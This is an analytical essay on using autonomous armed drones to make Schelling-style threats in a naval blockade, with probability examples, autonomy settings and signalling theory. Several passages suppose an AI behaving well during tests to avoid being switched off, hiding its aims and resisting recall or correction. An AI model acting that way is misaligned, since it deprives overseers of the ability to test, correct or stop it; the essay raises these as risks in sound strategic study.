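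**The rival must have some idea of how large the risk is.** The owner of Schelling's black box tells the Russians the odds. Accidents at least allow a rough estimate, because people can count them. Suppose the fleet has patrolled for 1,000 days without wrongly opening fire. By a standard statistical rule, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that the daily risk is below about 3 in 1,000. But a daily risk of 3 in 1,000 adds up to almost 9 per cent over a 30-day blockade, above the 2 to 4 per cent band in the earlier example. So even a clean record of nearly three years would not show that the risk was low enough to be useful.

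That record would also come from calm periods. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test in advance how two hostile swarms will interact, or foresee every outcome. The record is even weaker evidence about what an AI will do on its own initiative. If sinking ships serves the software's goal only during a blockade, 1,000 days without a blockade provide almost no evidence about what it will do in one. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well during tests because it had learned to recognize them, or because showing its plans early would get it switched off. Good behavior would then not reassure anyone who understood the problem. If the system hid its aims successfully, the owner and the rival might both be unaware that there was a threat.

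The risk must rise gradually. Schelling imagined a driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing away his gun. This works only because driving fast is somewhat dangerous. Schelling pointed out that if the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

Copies of the same software could create something close to that car. Suppose the owner sends out 300 drones, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of attacking by mistake. If the drones fail independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 3 per cent a day. Both governments would see an incident every month or so and could judge how dangerous the strait was becoming. But if all 300 share a flaw that the same unusual condition triggers in every drone at once, an attack comes about once in 27 years and involves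 the whole fleet. The average number of mistaken attacks is the same in both cases, but the second fleet has no small incidents to warn anyone, and its one incident is much more likely to start a war. A shared goal could have the same effect, since copies facing the same blockade may all find that the same plan serves their goal.

**The danger must end when the rival gives way.** Schelling's box stops once the Russians meet its owner's demands. In a less fanciful example, a small European nuclear power tells the Soviet Union to leave Hungary and sends one missile a day over Soviet territory, each with a random device that may explode it. Once the Soviet troops leave, the country can end the danger by sending no more missiles.

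A faulty drone already at sea doesn't resist a recall order, and it eventually runs out of fuel. But according to Altmann and Sauer, one advantage of autonomous weapons is that they can operate without a radio link that an enemy could jam. An owner who gives up that link can no longer recall them. An AI that plans well enough may also act on its own initiative to avoid being switched off, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. The owner can still promise the navy that the danger will end if its ships leave, but may be unable to keep that promise.

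### What the rival gets for complying

A rival's only reason to comply is the reduction in risk that complying brings. Suppose a navy faces a 10 per cent risk of war if it stays in the strait. If the drones are merely accident-prone, leaving cuts the risk to 1 per cent, a reduction of 9 points, because the drones have few chances to fire on its ships by accident once the ships have left. If the drones instead have aims of their own, and would go on to attack the ports from which a new blockade might come, leaving may cut the risk only to 8 per cent, a reduction of 2 points.

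Suppose that the island is worth 5 to each side and a war would cost each of them 95. If the navy stays, its government can expect

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 95 = −5.

If the government leaves, it gives up the island and keeps only the leftover risk. With accident-prone drones, that risk is an expected loss of 0.01 × 95, or about 1, so leaving is clearly better than staying. With goal-directed drones, it is 0.08 × 95, or 7.6, so the government should keep its navy where it is. The threat from goal-directed drones is more dangerous but less effective.

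The owner also does badly, even if the navy leaves. Winning the island while an 8 per cent risk of war remains is worth 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 95 = −3, which is worse than never having tried. With the accident-prone drones, winning is worth 4.

More generally, keep G for the prize, L for the loss in a war and r for the risk if the rival resists, with equal stakes on both sides, and let a be the share of that risk that remains after the rival complies. The rival should comply if

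r > G/(G + (1 − a)L),

and the owner gains from a successful threat if

r < G/(a(G + L)).

Schelling's formula counted only the threatener's losses from the leftover risk, which is the risk that war breaks out even after the rival gives way. That hardly matters when the risk is small, but such a war would also hurt the rival. The table uses the same stakes of 5 and 95.

| Share of the risk that remains after compliance | Lowest risk that moves the rival | Highest risk the owner should accept |
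|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 17% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% | 6.3% |

Once slightly more than half of the risk remains after the rival complies, no level of risk both persuades the rival to comply and benefits the owner. Making the drones more dangerous doesn't help, because the danger after compliance grows along with the danger before it.

Pauly and McDermott describe a similar problem with leaders who pretend to be mad. They conclude that a threat that leaves something to chance can't rest on unpredictability alone, because the target has to trust that submission will end the danger. They argue that this trust comes from relationships that take a long time to build. A rival may have dealt with a government for decades, but it has no such history with an AI that government has just deployed.

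### A fault, a subordinate or a third party

Pauly and McDermott sort the sources of chance in a nuclear crisis into accidents, a lack of self-control, and a lack of control over others. These differ mainly in who still has a choice.

After an accident, leaders on both sides still decide what to do next. Pauly and McDermott's examples include the Korean airliner that the Soviet Union shot down in 1983 and the Iranian airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988, neither of which led to war. They therefore compare the brink to a cliff with ledges, where a climber who slips lands hurt but can still choose whether to climb back up. A drone malfunction caused by a broken sensor is this kind of accident, because leaders can still choose how to respond.

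A state loses self-control when its leader panics, seeks revenge or acts on a false alarm. Software could supply the false alarm, causing an accident through a person's decision. It would be a stretch to describe a goal-directed AI as a loss of the state's self-control. Leaders have some sense of what a humiliated or frightened opponent might do because they know those feelings themselves, but nobody has that familiarity with a goal that a machine has learned.

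The closest parallel to an AI acting on its own initiative is a leader's imperfect control over subordinates. In September 1944 Sir Charles Portal, head of the Royal Air Force, instructed Sir Arthur Harris of Bomber Command to concentrate on German oil and transport. Harris went on bombing cities, and the following month only 6 per cent of his bomb tonnage fell on oil targets. In the Philippines, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita wanted to abandon Manila, but a local rear admiral disobeyed and fought for the city. Yamashita's side then had to support, as best it could, a defence it had not wanted. A government whose drones had sunk a blockading ship without orders could be in much the same position.

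Both officers wanted their own side to win but disagreed with their superiors about how. Drones that attack a blockade because they have learned to keep a shipping lane open are similar, as long as their operators can still stop them. But a government can also argue with a disobedient officer, replace him, or rely on his fear of a nuclear war. It may be able to do none of this with software that resists correction, which makes the system more like a third party to the crisis. Schelling listed adopting "headstrong allies" among the ways to raise the risk of a wider war. Such an ally has aims of its own, which a settlement may have to satisfy. If the drones would fight on until they reached their own goal, the two governments couldn't end the crisis by agreeing with each other.

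Pauly and McDermott also describe a case in which uncontrolled forces hurt people for reasons unrelated to the dispute. In 1576 Spanish soldiers pillaged Antwerp because their bankrupt king, Philip II, had not paid them. Concessions to Philip would hardly have spared the city. The massacre so enraged the Low Countries that they put aside their divisions and united against Spain, which undid a decade of Spanish strategy.

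Leaders would lose the final choice only if the AI itself held authority over nuclear weapons, like a commander who is given that authority in advance. Pauly and McDermott call this pre-delegation. Such an AI would create the most direct version of Schelling's threat.

### Whether initiative could make a better threat

An AI's own initiative would arguably serve its owner better than accidents do. Schelling compared Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily chance of a detonation increasing as the enemy moved from one wire to the next. The risk of accidents depends only roughly on a rival's conduct. It falls when ships and drones meet less often, but a drone with a faulty sensor may fire on a departing ship as readily as on an arriving one. A goal-directed system could hold fire while the fleet retreated and take more risks as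 the fleet advanced.

The danger from an AI acting on its own initiative would also be harder to avoid without giving way. After a few accidents, the navy might learn which manoeuvres confuse the drones, stop making them, and continue the blockade at less risk. But an AI looking for ways to open the shipping lane would adapt to the navy's new tactics, so staying would remain dangerous.

If the system works perfectly as a threat, staying carries a 10 per cent risk, as before, but leaving removes it entirely. Leaving therefore cuts the risk by 10 points, compared with 9 for accident-prone drones. This small gain depends on the navy's government believing that the system will stop. If there is a probability q that the drones would instead keep the risk at 8 per cent, the expected risk after leaving is 8q per cent. When q exceeds one in eight, that is more than the 1 per cent that remains with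 accident-prone drones. With the stakes used above, the navy should still leave unless it puts q above about two in three, but the owner would be running more risk than it needed to for the same result.

An AI that responds to a rival's conduct is useful only if its goal matches the owner's demand, even in ambiguous cases. A rival's navy might withdraw fifty miles and wait, or send its ships home but leave its submarines. The owner would have to specify which of these counts as compliance and confirm that the system had learned it. An owner able to do that could probably also have given the system a dependable rule about when to open fire, and then there would be no uncontrolled risk to threaten with. To make a good threat, the system has to be out of control when it starts fighting and under control when it stops. These requirements are compatible, since Schelling's watchdog roughly meets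 both, although it sometimes bites the wrong person. Engineers would have to produce this combination on purpose, for conditions they can't rehearse.

A rival can study a system that responds to its actions. The navy might discover that turning its ships around makes the drones de-escalate, and then do so every few days without lifting the blockade. A random process, such as a roulette wheel, can't be manipulated this way. Learning systems might come to recognize the trick, but they might then learn to ignore all withdrawals, including genuine ones.

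After the first sinking, the navy's government would also have to work out whether an accident or the drones' own initiative had caused it, and the wreck would probably look much the same either way. If a sensor had failed, the government might do best to pull back and let the drones stand down. But if the drones were pursuing a goal that retreat would not satisfy, pulling back would give them time and room to maneuver, and the government would have reason to consider destroying them while its ships were still in range.

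## Raising and lowering AI autonomy to change the risk in a crisis

Schelling wanted the danger in a crisis to grow gradually, so that a rival could feel the pressure and give way. A government facing a naval blockade could try to raise the danger this way by giving its armed drones more autonomy in steps. At first, an officer has to approve every shot. If the navy is still there a week later, the drones are allowed to fire unless an officer stops them, and a week after that they can fire with nobody watching. Each step raises the chance of an attack that the government did not order, and the government can promise to reverse the steps when the ships leave.

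Adjustable AI autonomy would improve on the black box, which its owner can neither stop nor turn down. The government would give up control over whether an attack happens on a particular day but would still control, at least roughly, how likely one is. The case for adjustable autonomy rests on argument and on how armed forces already handle weapons with adjustable settings.

### The settings

A government could change at least six things about the force in the strait.

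- Approval for each shot. An officer may have to confirm the target before a drone fires.
- The power to veto. A drone may fire unless an officer stops it, and the officer may have a minute to do so or two seconds.
- Permitted targets. The software may be free to attack only other drones, or also radars, or also ships with crews.
- Geographic limits. The drones may fight only near the island, or anywhere in the strait.
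- Time without contact. A drone that loses its radio link may fly home after ten minutes or carry on for days.
- Numbers. The owner may send fifty drones or five hundred.

Most of these change how often something goes wrong. The list of permitted targets also changes how bad the result is, because a wrecked drone is much less likely to start a war than a sunk destroyer. The geographic limit comes closest to what Schelling had in mind. If the drones need no approval within twenty miles of the island but always need it further out, the navy can lower its own risk by moving away, without waiting for the owner to act. That works only while the drones know where they are, which they may not if someone is jamming satellite navigation.

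### Fourteen days on each setting

The inputs in this example are all invented. Suppose the software picks a wrong target and tries to fire on 2 per cent of days. An officer who has to approve each shot catches 19 of every 20 such mistakes, so an attack gets through on 0.1 per cent of days. An officer with only a short time to veto catches 3 in 4, so an attack gets through on 0.5 per cent of days. With nobody watching, the figure is 2 per cent. If h is the daily chance of an attack, the chance of at least one in fourteen days is 1 − (1 − h)^14. The last column of the table uses the earlier example's assumption that one attack in ten leads to war.

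| Setting | Unordered attack, per day | Unordered attack, over fourteen days | War, over fourteen days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves each shot | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Officer can veto | 0.5% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Nobody watching | 2% | 24.6% | 2.5% |

In the earlier example, the navy's government would withdraw if the risk of war exceeded 2 per cent, and the drones' owner could accept up to 4 per cent. Only the highest setting puts the risk in that range, and at that setting there is about a one-in-four chance that the drones attack somebody. A government that wanted the island without bloodshed might find that chance too high.

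The lower settings would serve mainly as warnings. If the owner spends five days on each lower setting and then four days on the highest, the chance of an attack is about 3 per cent over the first ten days and 10.5 per cent over all fourteen. A navy that expects the move to the highest setting has a good reason to leave on the tenth day.

The figures depend heavily on how readily the officers approve what the software proposes. Leys points to the friendly-fire incidents of the Patriot air-defence missile in the Iraq War, when the army had trained operators to trust the software against threats too fast for humans to react to. If the officers in the strait approve nearly everything, requiring their approval achieves little, and the owner would think the daily risk was 0.1 per cent when it was close to 2 per cent.

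It could not easily find this out. Even at 2 per cent a day, an attack happens only about once in 50 days, so a whole crisis could pass without one on any setting. If the true daily chance of an attack on the highest setting were 4 per cent, the risk of war over the fortnight would be about 4.4 per cent, more than the owner should accept. If it were 1 per cent, the risk of war would be about 1.3 per cent, and the navy should stay.

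### The Phalanx gun

Crews already change settings like these on weapons in service. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for a target, evaluate it, track it, fire at it and assess the result by itself. Leys explains that a crew can set it to engage incoming missiles automatically because they could lose the ship while waiting for a sailor's approval.

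On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 of the crew. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile low-flying aircraft. He said the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded, according to *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* in the Los Angeles Times. An unnamed official told the same newspaper, in *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, that in manual mode the gun would not have fired but should have sounded alarms.

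Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the formal investigation, concluded instead that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack. In his report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released after a records request, he found that nobody had put it even into manual mode, and that the sailor assigned to operate it had left the control room nearly twenty minutes before the first missile hit.

A gun in automatic mode can also do harm. On 25 February 1991, off the coast of Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses the radar of incoming missiles. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri without hurting anyone. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *Friendly-fire Incidents*, calls this a malfunction and says it happened during a real missile attack, which a British destroyer defeated.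 The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes a separate alarm, which began when another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a missile. If the Phalanx fired during that alarm, a single mistaken report led an automatic gun to fire on its own side.

Brindel was weighing the danger of missing a missile against that of shooting down a harmless aircraft, and there is no sign that he was trying to frighten anyone. His case therefore shows only that commanders can change a weapon's autonomy and do so for practical reasons. The Phalanx would also be a poor way to put pressure on an adversary, because it can hit only what comes close to the ship. Longer-range weapons would work better, but there is less evidence about their autonomy settings. Leys mentions robotic sentries built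 for the border between the two Koreas, which as of 2018 were known to have operated only in non-autonomous modes.

### When the setting changes by itself

Leys reports that the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, treats autonomy as a division of tasks between people and computers. That division may differ from one part of a mission to another and change during the mission. For example, a pilot might pick the targets for a group of drones that choose their own flight paths, and later leave both jobs to the drones. The usual classification, with a human in, on or out of the loop, makes autonomy look like a fixed property of a weapon.

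Lost communications are an obvious reason for such a shift. Leys expects an enemy to attack satellites and command networks early in a war. Even without an attack, a large fleet of drones could overload the links, because every drone has to report to somebody. He describes CODE, an American research program that aimed to let several drones fly to an objective and find, identify and kill targets there, with one operator in the area or no direct operator. The designers wanted drones that would stay useful when the enemy cut their links. His account implies that an enemy's actions could raise the drones' autonomy without any decision by the government that owns them.

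That would be a problem in the strait, where the navy has good reason to jam the drones' radio links as a normal way to defend its ships. If the software lets a drone keep fighting after it loses contact, jamming cuts off the officers' control and raises the daily risk from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The navy would have increased the risk while trying to protect itself, and it might blame the drones' owner for the result.

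Leys then describes five imaginary crises as illustrations, not predictions. In the first, a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several politicians, and Russia says that its targeting software may have malfunctioned, a claim nobody can check. The United States, which doesn't want to fight Russia over it, can treat the attack as an accident and look for a diplomatic way out. Such an excuse makes it easier to keep an attack that nobody ordered from leading to war. But it also makes it harder for a state to frighten its rivals with drones, because a rival that expects everyone to accept the excuse has less to fear.

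The second crisis begins when an American fighter, escorted by four autonomous drones, enters airspace that China claims. One of the escorts rams a Chinese drone that it classifies as dangerously close. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more unmanned patrols. Leys thinks that autonomous weapons may make such crises more frequent but less dangerous, because no pilot dies and the public demands less revenge. The number of drones, one of the settings listed above, rises on both sides, though neither government meant the increase as a threat.

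In the third, the United States considers replacing its troops in South Korea with robotic sentries. Schelling had argued that a small garrison reassures an ally because the soldiers would die in an invasion, and their country could hardly ignore their deaths. Robots can't provide that reassurance, but Leys suggests that Washington could restore its credibility by programming the sentries to strike North Korea once enough of its soldiers crossed the border, and to cut off American commanders' control at that moment. This is mostly a commitment threat, since the response to an invasion would be certain. But Leys points out that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could also set the sentries off, which adds an element of chance.

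The fourth crisis is less about shared risk. A dictator is attacking refugees, and stealthy autonomous aircraft let the United States bomb his forces without putting pilots in danger. The threat becomes easier to believe because the Americans risk little by carrying it out. This is nearly the opposite of Schelling's case, where the threatener is in danger too.

Leys's last crisis scenario poses the greatest challenge to the idea that states can adjust the risk. An American drone fires first on a Chinese radar, and both machines are destroyed, so nobody can recover the records that might explain why. Before the fighting wrecks its satellites, the United States orders a few autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles, which cannot receive the news, sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials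 have to admit that they can't call the submersibles off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

Here the United States strongly wants to lower the risk and has the authority to do so, but it cannot send the order. At the invented rates above, if the drones spend another two weeks out of contact near ships they classify as hostile, there is a 24.6 per cent chance of an attack after the crisis has formally ended. Limiting how long a weapon may act alone would reduce this risk. But a shorter limit also makes the drones easier to defeat, because the enemy only has to jam them and wait for them to return to base.

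### Compared with nuclear alerts

Governments can already raise shared risk in steps by putting their forces on alert. American forces have five levels of readiness, from DEFCON 5 in peacetime to DEFCON 1 when nuclear war is imminent. An alert increases the chance of a false alarm, and it was Schelling's first example of a threat that leaves something to chance. Raising the drones' autonomy is similar, since it can also be done in steps and has an ordinary military purpose that a rival may mistake for something else. Drones that need no radio link are harder to jam, just as bombers spread across more airfields are harder to destroy.

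A government can raise the risk in smaller steps with drones than with nuclear weapons. An unordered drone attack might sink a ship but leave both governments time to think, whereas an unordered nuclear launch would itself be the disaster. A government using drones would therefore find it easier to start, and could increase the pressure further before the danger became extreme.

In other respects, alerts are easier to manage than AI autonomy. An alert usually leaves the decision to fire with the same people and shortens the time they need to carry it out, while higher autonomy removes people from the decision. Armed forces have also practised going on and off alert for decades, and their crews can hear the order to stand down.

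A nuclear alert is also hard to hide, because aircraft move, crews report for duty and submarines leave port. It is tiring and expensive, and crews can't sit in cockpits for months, so commanders always have a reason to return to normal. A software setting takes almost no money or effort to keep high, so a government could leave it there long after the blockade had ended because nobody had a pressing reason to change it.

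### What the navy can see

The navy would have great trouble telling which setting the drones were on. A drone that needs an officer's approval for each shot looks the same as one that doesn't, and on most days the two would behave alike. If the navy thought the drones equally likely to be on the lowest or the highest setting in the table, fourteen quiet days should raise its belief in the lowest only from 50 to about 57 per cent. The owner might move through every step without its rival noticing, and would then have run the risk for nothing.

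If the navy did notice, it could take the change for a deliberate threat or preparation for an attack, when the owner may have raised autonomy because the radio links were failing or its officers could not keep up with so many drones. Lowering autonomy is just as ambiguous. An owner that restored human approval to protect its own ships from the drones might seem to be losing its nerve.

Drones can frighten a navy even if nobody sent them for that purpose. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that states using such weapons in a crisis, whether to manage it or to prepare for war, introduce something beyond their immediate control that still affects the opponent's psychology. But to use that fear as pressure, the drones' owner has to connect each increase in risk to something the navy is doing, which a hidden software change can't do.

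The owner can make the change visible by sending more drones, holding an exercise in which they fight without radio contact while the navy watches, and announcing that from Monday they will need no approval within twenty miles of the island. The navy might also detect the change with its own listening equipment, since radio traffic to the drones would probably drop if they were operating alone. The navy might not believe the announcement, or might attack before Monday. Still, with a date and a boundary announced, it would know what was changing and how to avoid the danger, which is much of what Schelling's threat requires.

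The navy would learn rather little about the risk from the evidence it can gather most easily. It can count drones, but if the risk rises in proportion to their number, fifty drones with nobody watching are about twice as dangerous as five hundred whose officers approve each shot. An exercise shows what the software can do, but not whether the owner has allowed it to do so that day. A large deployment also does not prove that the owner cares much about the island. Sterbenz and Trager argue that governments lose dramatically fewer lives and less money and political support when they use force with autonomous weapons, so a government that sends them has given up less than one that sends soldiers.

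Visible measures may work better for lowering the risk, if the owner is willing to withdraw the weapons as well as end their freedom to fire. An announcement that officers are approving shots again would be no easier to check than the original announcement. The navy can watch and count drones going back to port, but their return could take days, and the owner could recall only the drones it could still reach.

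## Whether a rival would believe that a state cannot control its AI forces

Suppose the drones' owner tells the blockading navy that it can no longer guarantee what the drones will do. If the navy believes this and leaves, the owner gets the island. But an owner with complete control over its drones would want that outcome just as much, so it has the same reason to make this announcement. The navy's government can work this out, so it should ignore the announcement.

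Game theorists call a statement like this cheap talk, because a liar can make it as easily as an honest government. Suppose the navy's government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner has really lost control of its drones. Staying carries a 3 per cent risk of war if the owner has lost control and no risk if it is lying, so the overall risk is 0.9 per cent. In the earlier example, the navy's government would withdraw at 2 per cent. To reach that level, it would have to be at least two-thirds sure that the drones were out of control.

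### Costly signals

The usual remedy is to do something that a liar would be unwilling to do. Sterbenz and Trager describe two ways. A state can incur a sunk cost, which it bears whatever happens next, as when it mobilizes an army. Or it can tie its hands by making a later retreat more damaging to itself, as when a leader issues a public threat that voters would punish him for dropping. Both can show resolve, because a state that cares little about an island will not sacrifice much to get it.

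Neither is nearly as good at showing a lack of control. Voters can't punish a government for breaking its word if all it said was that its drones might misbehave. With sunk costs, the navy can't tell from the spending whether the drones are reliable. In the earlier example, the owner valued the island at 2 points, and before any drones sail, it would spend up to 2 points to convince the navy in either case.

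Once unreliable drones are at sea and beyond recall, the owner also faces an average loss of 0.03 × 48, or 1.44 points, if the navy stays. If the navy's departure would end the danger, the owner should be willing to give up as much as 3.44 points to make the navy leave, while a bluffer would give up no more than 2. A gesture that meant giving up 3 points would therefore be convincing. But no government would plan to give up 3 points for an island worth 2, so this kind of proof suits only an owner that lost control by mistake and wants the danger over.

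Governments have often gained credibility by putting their own people at risk. The 2017 Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Trumpian unpredictability remains foreign policy liability* quotes Schelling on what the small Allied garrison in Berlin could do: "Bluntly, they can die." Sterbenz and Trager call such a force a tripwire and say it works as a signal in two ways, since the government risks lives at once and would find it hard to back out later.

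Autonomous weapons remove soldiers from the fighting. Sterbenz and Trager contrast Vietnam, where the United States lost 10 per cent of its aerial personnel, with 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015, in which it lost no pilots. They argue that the effect on threats depends on the rival. A state is ready to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of war. Suppose a strong state has an 80 per cent chance of winning something worth 10. If a war fought by soldiers would cost it 9, it won't fight, and its threats are bluffs. If machines cut the cost to 3, it will fight, and a weak rival should believe its threats without a costly signal.

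A strong state still risks heavy losses in a war with a rival that can bomb its cities, however many machines do the fighting. Sending machines against such a rival proves little, so Sterbenz and Trager expect evenly matched states to go on putting soldiers at risk. They also argue that a strong state facing a weak one has so little to lose if talks fail that its diplomatic warnings do little to convince the weak state. The strong state may then have to rely on a reputation for following through, which gives both sides another reason to fight.

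The two governments in the island dispute can each destroy the other, so sending drones is weak evidence of how much their owner cares. Schelling's kind of threat can work without proof of resolve if the danger is plain, but the owner has to prove the danger. Having sailors work among the drones every day, the old way to signal resolve, would weaken that proof by suggesting that their commanders trust the software. The rival navy would learn more from seeing the owner's ships keep their distance. A bluffer could order the same detour, but it would lose patrols and fishing grounds while it kept up the pretence.

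Costly signals may also be less credible than theorists have assumed. Zegart (2018) found this in a survey of 259 foreign military officers, reported in *Cheap fights, credible threats*. She argues that drones can make threats credible in other ways, by sustaining a long campaign and making precise punishment certain. Both advantages depend on the state controlling its drones, so a state that claimed to have lost control would be giving up those advantages.

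### What could count as evidence

To raise its estimate of the probability that the loss of control is real from 30 per cent to two-thirds, the navy's government needs evidence about 4.7 times as likely to come from an owner that has lost control as from one that is pretending.

The owner could publish tests in which the drones picked the wrong targets. This would embarrass it and show its other enemies that its weapons are unreliable. The results would also be easy to fake, since the owner chooses the tests and can run them on an old version of the software. Even if they were real, it could repair the fault the day after publishing. Outsiders will believe a report only if they can check it, but the detail they need would also help the navy defeat the drones. For example, if the software mistakes a certain radar signal for an incoming missile, the navy can switch off that radar near the drones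 and continue the blockade, or broadcast the signal from a decoy so that the drones waste their ammunition.

Outside evaluators could avoid some of this by publishing a failure rate and keeping the details private. Their verdict would be harder for a bluffing state to fake, though the state could give them a deliberately faulty copy of the software and load a better one into its drones. The evaluators would therefore have to inspect drones in service, and do so repeatedly, because software can be updated quickly. The state would have to show outsiders the workings of weapons it might soon need, and one leak could make them useless. It would also have to explain why it had asked experts to find faults and then left them unrepaired.

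A real accident may not convince a rival, even though it harms the owner most and looks like the best evidence of poor control. An owner with good control could order an attack and blame the software, an excuse as hard to check as Russia's in Leys's first scenario. In the earlier example, unwatched drones attacked somebody without orders on 2 per cent of days, and drones that needed an officer's approval did so on 0.1 per cent. If the navy ruled out a bluff, an attack would be 20 times as likely from unwatched drones and would raise its belief that the drones are unwatched from 30 to about 90 per cent. If it thinks an owner with good control would bluff in this way on 1 per cent of days, an attack is only about 1.8 times as likely from unwatched drones, and its belief rises to just 44 per cent. Each accident also helps the navy learn what sets the drones off.

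Visibly removing the means of recall is closer to Schelling's black box. The owner could invite foreign officers to watch technicians take the radios out of the drones, or blow up the control station on camera. This would be a serious sacrifice, because the owner could no longer call off the danger if the navy left. The owner could also fake it, since a second receiver is easy to hide and a timer in the software could bring every drone home on a fixed date. Taking out the radios does not show the navy how to disable the drones, and it protects them from jamming. However, it proves only that the owner can't stop them. A drone with no radio may still behave well, so the owner would also need evidence that the drones' software makes dangerous mistakes.

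The navy will probably trust what its own spies find more than anything the owner shows it. An intercepted message in which an officer complains that the drones ignored an order is credible because the owner didn't mean the navy to read it. The owner could plant such a message, but it would have to keep many other channels consistent with the story. Spies also miss things. *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) describes how Khrushchev moved medium-range missiles to bases near Berlin to frighten Washington, but American intelligence largely failed to notice until much later. If the navy's spies get close enough to the software to confirm that it is faulty, they may also learn how to exploit the fault, which would give the navy an alternative to leaving.

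### Owners who are wrong about their own forces

The discussion so far has assumed that the owner knows whether it can control its drones, but it may wrongly believe that it can. A clean record of nearly three years, as in the earlier example, would not rule out a dangerous level of risk, and officials who have spent years on a project have reasons to find such a record reassuring. The owner would then run the risk without using it as a threat, and if the navy were equally confident in the owner's control, nobody would feel threatened.

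The rival might also know more than the owner about whether the owner can control its drones. If both states train their software in similar ways, the rival's engineers may have found a fault in their own drones and suspect that the owner's share it. But the owner would probably dismiss a warning from the rival's government as a trick to get the drones withdrawn, just as the rival might dismiss the owner's claim that it cannot control them.

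The owner may also announce that it has lost control, believing this to be false, when it has in fact lost control. The navy reasonably ignores the announcement and stays, so both governments face a danger that neither believes exists. An owner that doesn't know how reliable its drones are is in a better position, because an unknown risk can deter as effectively as a known one if the rival's estimate of it is high enough. But the owner still has to persuade the navy that its uncertainty is real.

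Schelling did not expect governments to advertise their own failings, and official statements on military AI mostly promise human control. But as his example of nuclear alerts showed, a threat can exist without anyone stating it. If governments come to believe that armed AI systems are generally unreliable, the navy may be wary of the drones even while their owner insists that they are safe. The owner's assurances would also be weak evidence, because it could give them whether or not they were true. But this general fear would be of little use as pressure, because it would not rise or fall with what the navy did.

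### The madman theory

The nearest evidence comes from research on leaders who seemed irrational. The madman theory holds that rivals can believe threats from a leader they think is mad that they would never believe from a sane one. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) traces the idea to a 1959 lecture by the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg. In Ellsberg's account, a blackmailer only had to seem "at least 1% likely to do anything" if the victim would accept almost no risk of war. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice.

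Richard Nixon, who gave the theory its name, tried it on the Soviet Union in 1969. He secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten the Soviets into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge explain that he chose forces whose movements the public and America's allies would not notice, since both would have objected. Soviet officials saw changes at several places around the world but had no idea what they meant, and Nixon gained nothing. The alert did not make the Soviets perceive more risk, but it did increase the real risk, since it forced the air force to relax its safety rules and led to a near-accident with a nuclear-armed bomber.

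Seitz and Talmadge conclude that madman tactics usually fail because the rival misses the message, disbelieves it, or doubts that giving way will bring peace. Nixon had trouble getting his message across because he sent it in secret. *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Donald Trump does openly with Iran what Nixon did in secret. But Seitz and Talmadge argued in 2020 that Trump's open threats to Iran and North Korea won him little, partly because neither country could tell what would satisfy him. They studied few cases, and some of the demands would have been hard to win by any method, as they admit about North Korea's nuclear weapons.

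McManus thinks that whether seeming mad helps a leader depends on the kind of madness. She separates leaders with extreme aims from leaders who don't weigh consequences at all, and asks whether each kind of madness covers one issue or everything. A leader who seems mad about one issue may do well, because rivals can give way on that issue and expect peace. She cites British officials in 1938, who thought Hitler half mad but hoped that he wanted only to unite German speakers. Leaders who seem mad about everything do badly, because rivals expect to face the same danger again after giving way. In her account, the Reagan administration saw Muammar Qaddafi this way and eventually bombed Libya.

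In a statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox*, McManus (2020) compared pairs of leaders year by year and found that states were more likely to start military disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness. Even a leader with a slight reputation was about 1.4 times as likely to become a target. When leaders with a strong reputation started a dispute themselves, the other side was more likely to respond in kind. However, a slight reputation seemed to help leaders whose country held less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

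That describes the weaker state in the strait, but I would not build a strategy on it. McManus found the advantage for weak countries only after correcting a coding error in her measure of relative power, and one of the estimates behind it is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than usual. The finding about strong reputations rests on about 14 of her 759 disputes. Leaders may also gain a reputation for madness by starting disputes, which would make the reputation a result of conflict, although she controls for how many disputes each leader had recently started.

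A threat based on unreliable AI avoids some of the difficulties of pretending to be mad, and survey experiments suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more believable in some circumstances. Seitz and Talmadge point out that a leader who plays the madman has to convince rivals that he might start a catastrophe on purpose, while still in control of events. The drones' owner can admit to being sensible and frightened, because it has to establish a fact about software, which outsiders can in principle test in a way they could not test Nixon's state of mind. The Soviets had also watched Nixon for years, and one of their officials remarked that he regularly exaggerated his intentions. New software has no such history, so a rival has less reason to dismiss the danger, but a single update can change the danger overnight.

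McManus's distinction applies fairly well to AI forces. Drones that misfire only when hostile ships come too close resemble a leader who is mad about one issue, and those ships can avoid the danger by leaving. Drones that might attack anyone at any time are more like Qaddafi as Washington saw him.
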